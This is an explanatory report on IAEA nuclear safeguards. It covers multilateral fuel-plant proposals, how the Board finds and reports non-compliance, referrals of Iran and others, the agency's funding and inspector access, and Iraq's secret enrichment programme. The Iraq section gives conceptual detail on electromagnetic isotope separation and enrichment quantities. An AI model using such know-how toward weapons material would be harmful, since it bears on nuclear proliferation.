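The agency's other argument was that a ban on spreading the technology would fail. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain treated nuclear technology as secret until the mid-1950s, but secrecy could not stop other countries from developing it. They kept enrichment classified after that, yet ten or more countries had acquired it by 1983. When exporting countries added new conditions to nuclear sales in the 1970s, many importers objected that these went beyond the NPT. Their objections are only indirect evidence of how states would have received a ban on making fuel. But such a ban would have required non-nuclear-weapon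 states to give up more than the NPT did, and 118 of them had joined the treaty by the end of 1982.

The booklet estimated that 20 to 30 countries were technically able to make nuclear explosives and said that the number might double within decades. It said any of them could change course "without too much loss of time". The agency's answer was to keep inspecting their nuclear work so that other governments would at least know about it.

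### Proposals for shared fuel plants

The idea of international ownership later returned on a smaller scale, with several countries sharing enrichment or reprocessing plants. *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (Pellaud, 2005) lists four international efforts between 1975 and 1987, covering regional fuel centres, the fuel cycle as a whole, plutonium storage and guaranteed supplies. The study of the whole fuel cycle found no easy technical way to stop countries from obtaining bomb material, and the proposals for regional centres came to nothing.

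The idea revived after ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head, appointed an expert group in 2004. He had warned, in a passage von Knebel quotes, that a country with a full fuel cycle could be only months from a weapon. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), considered guaranteeing fuel supply, converting national plants to shared ownership, and building new joint plants.

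Two European companies already offered models for multinational enrichment. In Urenco, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany shared the management and oversight of enrichment. In Eurodif, several countries paid for a plant in France and received enriched uranium, but the work stayed in France. Eurodif's arrangement did more to contain the technology. Urenco's centrifuge designs leaked in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took them to Pakistan.

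A multinational staff would make secret diversion harder, because each country's employees could watch the others. But the host could expel the foreigners, leave the NPT and run the plant itself, the danger Baruch had described in 1946. Customers also had little need of a new joint plant, because they could already buy fuel easily. The expert group noted that a power plant in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years.

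The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists later schemes, including a Russian enrichment centre at Angarsk, a German proposal for an internationally run plant, and a US fuel reserve. Russia opened its centre to foreign shareholders, but nobody built the German plant.

The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan as a last resort for countries whose normal supply has broken down. The bank received its first uranium in October 2019 and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. No country had asked for any when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Countries do not have to give up enrichment to use the bank, so it may reassure buyers without limiting what they can build.

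## From a finding to the Security Council

States have kept control of their own enrichment plants, so the safeguards system depends on how other governments respond when inspectors find a breach. In practice, governments on the Board of Governors decide whether to call something a breach and when to report it to the Security Council, although the written procedure is short and nearly automatic.

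### The steps on paper

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to "remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and must report the non-compliance to the Security Council.

The Board can make the finding, demand a remedy and report the case together or separately, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) by Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department. It usually does all three in one resolution, which it asks the Director General to send to the UN in New York.

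Article III.B.4 of the Statute also requires the agency to notify the Council if its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". The Board does not have to find noncompliance first, so it could alert the Council during an investigation. The Board relied only on Article XII.C when it reported Libya in 2004, but cited both articles in its 2005 resolution on Iran.

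The model safeguards agreement of 1972 has two paragraphs on enforcement, and neither contains the word "noncompliance". Paragraph 18 allows the Board to demand any action it considers "essential and urgent" for verification, not only access for inspectors. Under paragraph 19, if the agency cannot confirm that the state has diverted no nuclear material to explosives, the Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

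Inspectors therefore do not have to find a bomb or prove that uranium is missing. The Board used both paragraphs against Iran in June 2026. Its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It also said it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to account for its material and let inspectors check the account.

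### The agency's own penalties

If a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance or recall supplied materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority, and the state must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it.

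In June 1994 the Board suspended all assistance to North Korea except medical projects, and North Korea left the agency three days later. It mined its own uranium and had built its own reactor and reprocessing plant, so its weapons programme did not need the agency's help. In March 2007 the Board suspended more than 20 aid projects in Iran, but the Security Council had already ordered states and the agency to restrict such help. Iran had obtained its centrifuge technology through A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and it kept installing centrifuges.

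The Board is not known to have ever recalled material or equipment as a punishment. The agency never became the large supplier of nuclear fuel that its founders expected, so it usually has little to take back.

The General Conference has never suspended a member for breaching a safeguards agreement. A suspended state would lose its vote and its part in the agency's meetings but keep its nuclear plants. It would also still have to accept inspections, because its safeguards agreement doesn't depend on membership. North Korea left the agency in 1994, but its safeguards agreement stayed in force.

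Article XII.C also allows the Board to direct the curtailment of assistance that "a member" provides. Read broadly, this could stop one government from building reactors for another, a far heavier penalty than the loss of a few training courses. But the article refers to a "recipient" state and to projects, so a supplier could argue that it covers only help arranged through the agency. Even on the broad reading, the penalty would hurt a government that can make its own bomb material much less than one that depends on foreign help.

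### No agreed definition

Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the agency's members have never tried to agree on what noncompliance means. Inspectors find many small errors in states' records, and nobody thinks each one should go to the Security Council, but it is hard to decide which are serious enough to refer.

*Reflections on the Meaning of "Diversion" and "Non-compliance"* (Carlson 2022), by a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that non-compliance means a material breach, one that defeats an essential purpose of the safeguards agreement. Carlson would have the Board apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board could not treat every unexplained gap as diversion, but it could act if diversion was more likely than not.

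Goldschmidt lists clear cases of noncompliance: failing to declare nuclear material, producing it secretly, obstructing inspectors, and building a nuclear facility without telling the agency. By this standard, Egypt was in noncompliance. In February 2005 the Director General reported that Egypt had failed to declare materials and experiments, including 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, and work on irradiated uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003. The Board made no finding of noncompliance and did not report Egypt to the Security Council.

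Board members seem to have reasoned that the amounts were small, that some of the work was old and that Egyptian scientists had published some of it. Goldschmidt rejects these excuses because publishing work in a journal does not declare it to the agency, and because the Board did not treat Iran's centrifuge tests as trivial even though they used only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride. He accepts that, unlike in Iran, the agency had no sign that Egypt's military was involved or that the country had a policy of concealment.

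Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, argues for judging each breach in context in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He examined the five findings the Board had made before its 2011 decision on Syria. In all five, inspectors had reported undeclared work related to making bomb material, evidence of deliberate concealment, and at least some grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to build a bomb. Board members had not demanded proof of any of this. Jenkins suggests that they treat these cases much as judges treat precedents.

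Jenkins acknowledges that a weakness of this approach is that the Board does not explain its decisions the way a court does. Governments can therefore disagree about what an earlier case established. But he thinks a precise definition would be worse, because a majority could excuse a dangerous breach by saying the wording did not cover it.

Even the choice of word can be a political decision. In 2003 the United States wanted the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance", expecting this to trigger a referral. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who told him he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and whether to use the term. They saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance" and "breach". According to Findlay, ElBaradei reported "breaches",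 and the Board adopted his language and did not use "non-compliance" until a later resolution.

Politics would still affect the finding if the Director General made it. ElBaradei openly opposed finding Iran in noncompliance in 2005, and Jenkins thinks there would probably have been no finding if ElBaradei had made the decision. Ambassadors on the Board follow instructions from their governments, which consider alliances and trade as well as the evidence. The Board tries to reach consensus and votes only when that fails.

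### Whether the Board must report a breach

Governments have long disagreed about whether Article XII.C gives the Board any choice over reporting non-compliance. In September 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the Board in a joint statement (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026) that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report its June 2025 finding against Iran. The wording of Article XII.C supports them, since the Board "shall report the non-compliance".

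Carlson argues that the word "may" in paragraph 19 of the model agreement gives the Board an extra option in uncertain cases and does not weaken its duty in clear ones. The argument relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants wrote and experts from other countries reviewed. According to that history, paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board act even when it could not reach a definite finding, and the negotiators also wanted to preserve the agency's existing powers under Article XII.C.

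Jenkins places the Board's discretion earlier in the process, at the finding itself. Article XII.C requires the Board to report noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", so the Board must first judge whether it has occurred. He reads the article together with Article III.B.4, which deals with international peace and security, and concludes that the Board may decide not to make a finding if a breach has no implications for peace. However, Article III.B.4 can also be read as an additional duty to inform the Council, rather than as a limit on what counts as noncompliance.

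Jenkins also defends discretion on practical grounds. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. To support the deal, the Board delayed a finding of non-compliance. An international commission on nuclear disarmament later criticised the delay. Its 2009 report, which Jenkins quotes, urged the agency to confine itself essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Jenkins replies that the same governments instruct their ambassadors in Vienna and New York, and that they gain from being able to use political judgement in both places.

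The Statute gives stronger support to a duty to report once the Board has made a finding. But it sets no deadline, as both Goldschmidt and Jenkins accept, so the Board can acknowledge the duty and still delay the report. It waited more than four months to report Iran after its September 2005 finding, and almost fifteen months after its June 2025 finding.

The four governments that called the duty mandatory had drafted the June 2025 resolution, which left the timing of the report open. Their joint statement listed five Board meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board could have sent the report but did not. They presented the delays as patience that Iran had failed to reward.

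Iran disputed the finding itself. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that Article XII.C requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach, and that the agency had never verified any diversion. This is a higher bar than paragraph 19, which lets the Board act when the agency cannot rule diversion out. Najafi also argued that American and Israeli attacks had made it impossible to inspect the damaged sites. That is a serious answer to complaints about access since the bombing, but it does not address the original finding, which the Board made the day before Israel's first attack. That finding concerned Iran's failure to account for uranium traces at undeclared sites (Al-Monitor, 2026).

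### Findings and referrals since 1991

Counts of noncompliance cases vary. Carlson, writing in 2022, counts the six states that the Board had found in noncompliance. Findlay counts eight by adding South Korea and Egypt. The Director General reported their breaches to the Board, but the Board did not find either state in noncompliance.

The table lists decisions in which the Board first found a state in noncompliance, reported it to the Security Council, or reopened a case after several years. It omits resolutions that repeated or widened a finding during the same dispute, such as those on North Korea in 1994 and Iran in June 2026.

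| State | Decision | Date | Document | Vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Finding and referral | 18 July 1991 | GOV/2532 | Large majority |
| Romania | Finding and referral, for information only | June 1992 | — | No vote |
| North Korea | Finding and referral | 1 April 1993 | GOV/2645 | 28–2–4 |
| North Korea | Further finding and referral | 12 February 2003 | GOV/2003/14 | 31–0–2 |
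| Libya | Finding and referral, for information only | 10 March 2004 | GOV/2004/18 | No vote |
| Iran | Finding | 24 September 2005 | GOV/2005/77 | 22–1–12 |
| Iran | Referral | 4 February 2006 | GOV/2006/14 | 27–3–5 |
| Syria | Finding and referral | 9 June 2011 | GOV/2011/41 | 17–6–11 |
| Iran | Finding | 12 June 2025 | GOV/2025/38 | 19–3–11 |
| Iran | Referral | 9 September 2026 | GOV/2026/61 | 23–3–8 |

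The Board used the words "for information only" to signal that it did not want the Council to punish Romania or Libya, whose governments had cooperated in revealing past violations.

Findlay wrote in 2016 that support for noncompliance findings had steadily declined. He attributed this mainly to a growing split between Western countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. He also thought that more technical and ambiguous evidence might have led some governments to abstain. The decline was not quite steady, since the 2003 resolution on North Korea won more votes than the one in 1993. But only 17 of the Board's 35 members supported the finding against Syria, which passed because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

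Both referrals of Iran won more votes than the findings that preceded them. Support rose from 22 to 27 in the first case and from 19 to 23 in the second. Waiting may have persuaded some governments that the Board had given Iran a fair chance, but the evidence for this is weak because some of the Board's seats changed hands between the votes and Iran's conduct changed too. Unpaid contributions can also affect the count. Under the Statute, a member that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote unless the General Conference makes an exception. In September 2026 one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

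### What the Security Council can do

A referral does not oblige the Security Council to do anything. The Council adopted no resolution in response to the reports on North Korea in February 2003 or Syria in June 2011. It can also act without a referral, because the UN Charter allows it to take up any threat to international peace. The agency's report gives the Council an official finding that a state has broken its obligations, which governments can use to argue for action.

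The mildest formal response is a statement by the Council's president. All fifteen members must agree to the text, and it does not bind the state. In April 2004 the president issued one on Libya, welcoming its decision to give up its weapons programmes. As Goldschmidt argues, the case shows that a report to the Council need not lead to sanctions. The Council can also pass a resolution that urges a state to cooperate without legally requiring it to.

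For stronger measures, the Council turns to Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then use three further articles:

- Article 40 covers provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. In July 2006 the Council used it to demand that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing.
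- Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as trade bans, asset freezes and cutting diplomatic relations. The Council first used it for sanctions on Iran in December 2006.
- Article 42 covers military action by air, sea or land, including blockades. The Council has never used it in response to a safeguards breach alone.

The Council does not have to use these articles in order. When it cites Article 41 in a resolution, it makes clear that it is not authorising force. It has no army or customs service of its own, so it relies on member states to stop shipments, freeze bank accounts or send forces.

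The Council can also use Article 41 to lift penalties. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provided for earlier resolutions on Iran to end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the steps required by the 2015 nuclear deal.

bne IntelliNews noted that the September 2026 referral of Iran did not itself impose sanctions. The next day Western governments asked the Council to fully revive the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National (2026).

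Western governments say the old sanctions had already returned in 2025 through snapback, a procedure that restored them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. China, Russia and Iran called that step "null and void" in the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement* (2026). New sanctions would need another resolution, which China or Russia could veto. Neither could veto putting Iran on the Council's agenda, because that is a procedural decision needing only nine votes.

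## The agency's budget and inspectors

The Security Council usually depends on inspectors to establish that a state has broken its agreement. Governments set the inspectors' budget, and each government can refuse to admit particular inspectors.

### A budget of €442 million

The agency's regular budget, which members fund through compulsory dues, is €442.1 million for 2026, the same as in 2025. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million, or 39% of the agency's running costs, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). That is about €900,000 for each state under safeguards. The rest pays for work on nuclear safety, energy, medicine and farming, and for administration. The preliminary figures for 2027 are the same, and the draft that members debated in May 2026 again included no increase (EU, 2026).

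The regular budget does not cover all the verification work the agency has planned:

| Nuclear verification in 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Running costs in the regular budget | 171.4 |
| Capital investment in the regular budget | 1.0 |
| Planned work and investment without regular funding | 51.3 |
| Total | 223.7 |

The agency must cover 23% of the plan with voluntary contributions, or drop or delay part of it. It depends on these contributions even more for verification outside its ordinary safeguards work, where 61% of planned spending has no regular funding.

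Voluntary contributions are less reliable than dues. Across the agency, they fell by €31.9 million (11.4%) in 2024, to about €248 million, according to the IAEA accounts for that year. This was still a third of the agency's revenue, though much of it was for development projects and nuclear security.

Donors can also choose what their money is spent on. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two Directors General, warn in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times) that this can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. It could also damage trust in the inspectors, because a state under investigation can point out that its rivals are paying for it.

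### Eleven days a year for each location

Staff account for 74% of the agency's running costs, so it cannot save much without employing fewer people or paying them less. Carlson and Tilemann put the number of inspectors at "some 800", but this seems too high. Inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, so 800 inspectors would average fewer than 18 days each. Eight hundred is closer to the size of the agency's whole safeguards department, which also employs analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. Probably a few hundred people regularly inspect plants.

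In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. The 2025 total was slightly lower and covered 191 states. Dividing the available money and time by 1,300 gives these rough averages, although the underlying figures come from different years:

| Average for each location | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Regular verification budget (2026) | €132,000 |
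| Verifications (2024) | 2.3 |
| Days in the field (2023) | 10.8 |

The €132,000 also covers work away from the site, such as analysing samples and satellite images. The count of field days includes travel and rest, so inspectors spend fewer than eleven days a year at the average location.

Locations differ widely in how much inspection they need. A university laboratory or hospital with very small amounts of nuclear material needs little, while a large enrichment or reprocessing plant needs far more. Cameras and seals reduce the need for visits, but inspectors still have to service the equipment and investigate anything unusual.

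The workload is likely to grow. Massimo Aparo, then head of the safeguards department, said that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still rising. Some governments have promised to triple the world's nuclear power capacity in the coming decades. The agency does not automatically get more money for inspections when a new reactor is built.

### Forty years of restraint

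Since the 1960s the main Western contributors to the UN system have met as the Geneva Group to restrain spending. According to Carlson and Tilemann, in the 1980s they began to insist on "zero real growth", which lets a budget rise only with prices. They later moved to "zero nominal growth", which keeps the budget fixed even when prices rise. The policy applied to UN bodies regardless of their work, so the IAEA faced it even as it took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran.

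There have been exceptions. In 2003 the agency's members agreed to raise the budget in real terms, mostly for safeguards, and they later revised the 2023 budget to offset part of the high inflation at the time. But for 2026 and 2027 they rejected even the agency's request for zero real growth.

The agency had calculated that it needed 3.8% more each year to keep up with prices. Without that increase, it has about €17 million less than it asked for in 2026 and, because price rises accumulate, €34 million less in 2027. If the €51 million shortfall is spread proportionally, verification loses about €20 million. The agency found €4.4 million in savings over the same two years, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

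Many governments that accept these budgets also say they are too small. The EU warned in May 2026 that repeated freezes were "real cuts" and would eventually affect the agency's work, but it supported the 2027 draft for the sake of consensus. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, said both the regular budget and the money for technical cooperation were below what it considered necessary, and insisted that the freeze should not set a precedent.

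Many developing countries joined the agency mainly for help with medicine, farming and energy, and do not want inspections to crowd out that help. The largest contributors want to limit what they pay. A budget needs a two-thirds majority, so neither group can easily get an increase that funds only its own priorities.

### Who pays, and who pays late

The agency bases members' dues on the UN's scale, which mainly reflects the size of each economy. The United States has the highest rate, at 25%, compared with 22% for the UN's own budget, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). Poorer members used to receive a discount on the cost of safeguards, and some still pay only 88% of their normal rate for safeguards. A group of 32 mostly wealthy states makes up the difference.

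The United States owes 25% of the agency's dues, at least €110 million for 2026, which equals nearly two-thirds of the verification budget. It and China together account for 45% of the dues, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Other large contributors, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, pay promptly.

Members should pay in January, or within thirty days of the agency's request if that is later. When a large contributor waits until late in the year, the agency must pay months of salaries from other members' payments and its reserves. In 2023, when members owed more than €200 million, Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would "grind to a halt" within about a month (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). Payments then arrived, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

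In November 2025, Grossi told the Board that late dues had again left the agency seriously short of cash, according to the EU (2025), whose members had all paid in full. The agency's accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million in unpaid dues, more than three months' running costs. The EU (2026) called this an unprecedented increase.

In June 2026 Grossi said the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency did not shut down, and its Board met in September. But Carlson and Tilemann still described an "ongoing financial crisis" that month, and pointed out that uncertainty about money forces staff to postpone or cancel work.

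The agency has proposed raising its emergency reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That is one month's spending and less than a third of the dues unpaid in the 2025 accounts. A larger reserve would give the agency more time when dues are late, but members would have to pay into it, and it would not make them pay their dues sooner.

The agency has little power over a member that pays late. Under the two-year rule on voting rights, the United States could at its current rate owe almost €220 million, half the agency's annual budget, before losing its vote. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has been enough to prevent very long defaults. The rule does not affect a state that pays every year but several months late.

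### A state's right to refuse inspectors

The agency cannot freely choose which inspectors it sends to a state. The IAEA's Statute requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the agreements it has made with them. Under the 1972 model safeguards agreement, the Director General must send the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and the agency must then propose a replacement.

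The Additional Protocol makes it harder for a state to block an inspector by not replying. The state can still refuse, but it must do so within three months of learning that the Board has approved the inspector. Otherwise, the inspector counts as accepted.

Governments wanted the right to refuse inspectors partly because inspectors see commercial secrets and may work close to military sites. A government may also suspect that an inspector is passing information to a foreign intelligence service. But the right also lets a state remove the inspectors who know its nuclear programme best. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, where member governments decide whether to act.

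Iran has used this right several times. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, shortly after the first UN sanctions, and two more in 2010, whom it accused of false reporting. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several others. Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including experts on enrichment. He called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Iran blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had criticised it at the Board.

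Inspections continued with other staff, but Iran had made them less effective without breaking an explicit rule. An inspector who has visited the same centrifuge halls for years is more likely to notice a change in the pipes or an unconvincing explanation. The agency cannot quickly train a replacement with the same experience, and Iran could reject that person too. In November 2024 Iran agreed only to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

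The special teams that the Security Council sent to Iraq after the 1991 war did not need Iraq's approval of their members. The agency could get similar freedom to choose inspectors elsewhere only if the Council imposed it or the state agreed to it.

### Whether more money would have helped

In Iran, lack of access has hindered inspections much more than lack of money. Fighting stopped all inspections there in February 2026, and by June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to Grossi's statement (IAEA, 2026). He attributed the gaps to the conflict and the lack of access, even though the agency was also running out of cash. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009, and a larger budget would not change that.

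Doubling the verification budget might raise the average to about 22 field days per location. But it would not give inspectors a new right to enter undeclared sites, stop governments from rejecting inspectors they distrust, or change the outcome of a Security Council vote.

Money matters more where governments let inspectors in. With more analysts, satellite images and laboratory capacity, the agency might notice a secret programme earlier or finish some of its 63 open evaluations sooner, though others would still have to wait for answers from the state. Better inspections might also deter a government from starting a weapons programme, but such successes are almost impossible to count. The failures in Iran and North Korea therefore do not show that a larger budget would be wasted.

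The agency's two largest contributors, the United States and China, also hold vetoes in the Security Council. Carlson and Tilemann call their late payments "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's programmes, though they cite no agency finding that changed because of late payment. Even without such pressure, underfunding makes inspectors less likely to provide the early warning that governments ask of them.

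The shortage could quickly become a problem if Iran readmits inspectors to the bombed sites. They would have to find and measure Iran's highly enriched uranium, examine damaged plants and decide where to put new seals and cameras. Grossi has offered to verify any agreement that ends the dispute. But the agency used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, so it would probably need extra contributions to do this work without cutting inspections elsewhere.

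## Iraq: a missed weapons programme, then inspections backed by the Security Council

During the 1980s Iraq passed the IAEA's routine inspections while secretly working on a nuclear bomb. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they found and dismantled the programme. In March 2003 they reported that they had seen no sign of its revival. They were right, but a US-led coalition invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

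### Israel's strike on Osirak

Saddam Hussein headed Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 until he became president in 1979. In those years Iraq hired French and Italian companies to build nuclear facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad. The best known was Osirak, a French research reactor. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, but the new facilities could have allowed it to try to make plutonium for a bomb, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*. The group, a US-led team headed by Charles Duelfer, searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, and its findings are often called the Duelfer report.

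Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started operating. The Security Council condemned the attack. Defenders of the strike argue that without it Iraq might have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that secretly making plutonium at Osirak would have been difficult, because the reactor was under safeguards and depended on French suppliers. They argue that the attack pushed Saddam towards plants hidden from outsiders.

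The Iraq Survey Group partly supports the critics, concluding that the strike and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue uranium enrichment more secretly. Iraq set up an office for enrichment research in January 1982, seven months after the attack. But it took few serious steps towards building plants until about 1987, and it had begun buying large amounts of uranium in 1979, before the strike. The strike therefore probably changed Iraq's method more than its ambition. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how quickly Iraq could have obtained plutonium from a reactor under inspection, which nobody can now test.

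### The part of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw

Iraq did much of its secret research at Tuwaitha itself. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, work on gaseous diffusion occupied three large buildings there from 1982 to 1987. This method enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through barriers with very fine pores. Another team worked on electromagnetic enrichment elsewhere on the site.

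IAEA inspectors had been visiting Tuwaitha for years, but only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Dimitri Perricos, who led inspections in Iraq after the war, said they had seen three or four buildings: the two reactors, a small store and a small fuel laboratory. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as surprised to find a whole research area where inspectors had never been. In an interview published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, he recalled that the area lay behind earth banks.

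Inspectors correctly concluded that the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was. The mistake was to treat that as a sufficient check on the whole country. Baute (2004) explains in *Timeline Iraq* that governments assumed states which had joined the NPT would keep their promises, and asked the agency only to verify what those states declared. Baute, who later led the agency's work in Iraq, believes Iraq could not have hidden most of its activities at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already had the powers in the Additional Protocol. He is probably right about Tuwaitha, since the protocol covers every building on a declared nuclear site. But Iraq built its largest enrichment plants elsewhere, and inspectors would have needed some clue to look there.

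The agency also got little warning from Iraq's uranium accounts. Iraq bought about 486 tonnes of yellowcake from Portugal and Niger, but full safeguards do not cover this ore concentrate. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had also bought uranium dioxide from Brazil in 1982 without declaring it to the agency.

### Sorting uranium with magnets

Iraq's preferred method of enrichment was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. Operators heat a uranium compound and remove an electron from each uranium atom, which gives the atom an electric charge. An electric field then accelerates the atoms, and a magnet bends their path into a curve with this radius:

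r = √(2mV/q) / B

Here m is the atom's mass, V is the accelerating voltage, q is the charge and B is the strength of the magnetic field. Only the mass differs between the two kinds of uranium. Since √(238/235) is about 1.006, uranium-238 follows a curve about 0.6% wider than uranium-235's. After a half-circle 2.4 metres across, the two kinds land about 15 mm apart, so operators can collect them in separate pockets.

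The method is slow and uses a lot of electricity because each machine handles only a thin stream of atoms. Other countries had long since moved to more efficient methods. But scientists had published the details, and Iraq's engineers could build the machines, so the method suited a country that wanted to avoid attention.

Iraq chose Tarmiya, about 60 km north of Baghdad, for its first full-scale plant. Large separators would do the initial enrichment and smaller ones would bring the product to weapons grade. Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, partly in case it lost Tarmiya. Dillon and Baute estimate in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (2001) that the two plants together would have produced about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. If Iraq had been able to feed them uranium already enriched to 4%, their output could have more than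 tripled.

Iraq was also developing centrifuges at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. From 1988, German engineers supplied it with designs based on Urenco's. By 1991 Iraq had built and run one advanced centrifuge, which could do about 2 units of enrichment work a year, according to Dillon and Baute. That centrifuge would have taken about a century to produce 1 kg of weapons-usable material from natural uranium.

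When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq had eight of the large separators working at Tarmiya. It had spent more than three billion dollars and employed several thousand people on the programme, but had made no more than a few grams of bomb-usable material. Two former inspectors, David Kay and Jay Davis, estimated that when Iraq invaded Kuwait it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a first bomb. Iraq would have had to finish its incomplete plants on schedule to meet that timeline. Milhollin (1993), in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, cited the estimate to the US Congress.

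### The plan to use reactor fuel

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. It planned to divert this fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards, and enrich some of it further.

Iraq planned to use 50 centrifuges. Each would have done 2 units of enrichment work a year, for a total of about 100, which is nearly enough to enrich one significant quantity of uranium from 60% to 90%. A state that already has highly enriched fuel can therefore produce weapons-grade uranium in a small hidden plant.

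Iraq never built the 50-machine plant, and it still had problems recovering uranium from the fuel and designing the bomb. When inspectors returned in May 1991, the fuel appeared to be intact. Iraqi officials had buried some of it in pits in farmland, but they readily showed inspectors where it was and helped them verify it (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). Inspectors did not learn of the crash programme until 1995.

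### The ceasefire terms

The Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons or any part of a programme to make them. It also had to declare everything relevant within 15 days, hand over its bomb-usable material and accept urgent inspections. The Council gave the IAEA 45 days to plan the removal or destruction of the programme, and another 45 to carry out the plan once it was approved. Iraq could not freely export oil again until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

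The Council also set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM chose additional sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit and helped them with logistics. An IAEA Action Team, which reported directly to the Director General, took over the nuclear work. It began with three professional staff and borrowed inspectors and weapons experts as needed.

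These inspectors could go anywhere at any time, without warning, and demand to see people, documents and equipment. Their authority did not depend on Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement. The IAEA's long-term monitoring plan, which the Council approved in Resolution 715 on 11 October 1991, set out their rights in detail. Dillon and Baute call these rights "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

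### Warning shots and stolen documents

Iraq first replied that it had no nuclear weapons, materials or facilities of the kinds listed. When pressed, it declared little more than the material and buildings the agency already knew about. Inspectors started work at Tuwaitha on 15 May 1991, with help from foreign intelligence. Perricos recalled a specialist in the Action Team's office sorting photographs of Tarmiya into two piles, one for each stage of enrichment. The specialist recognised the layout from Oak Ridge.

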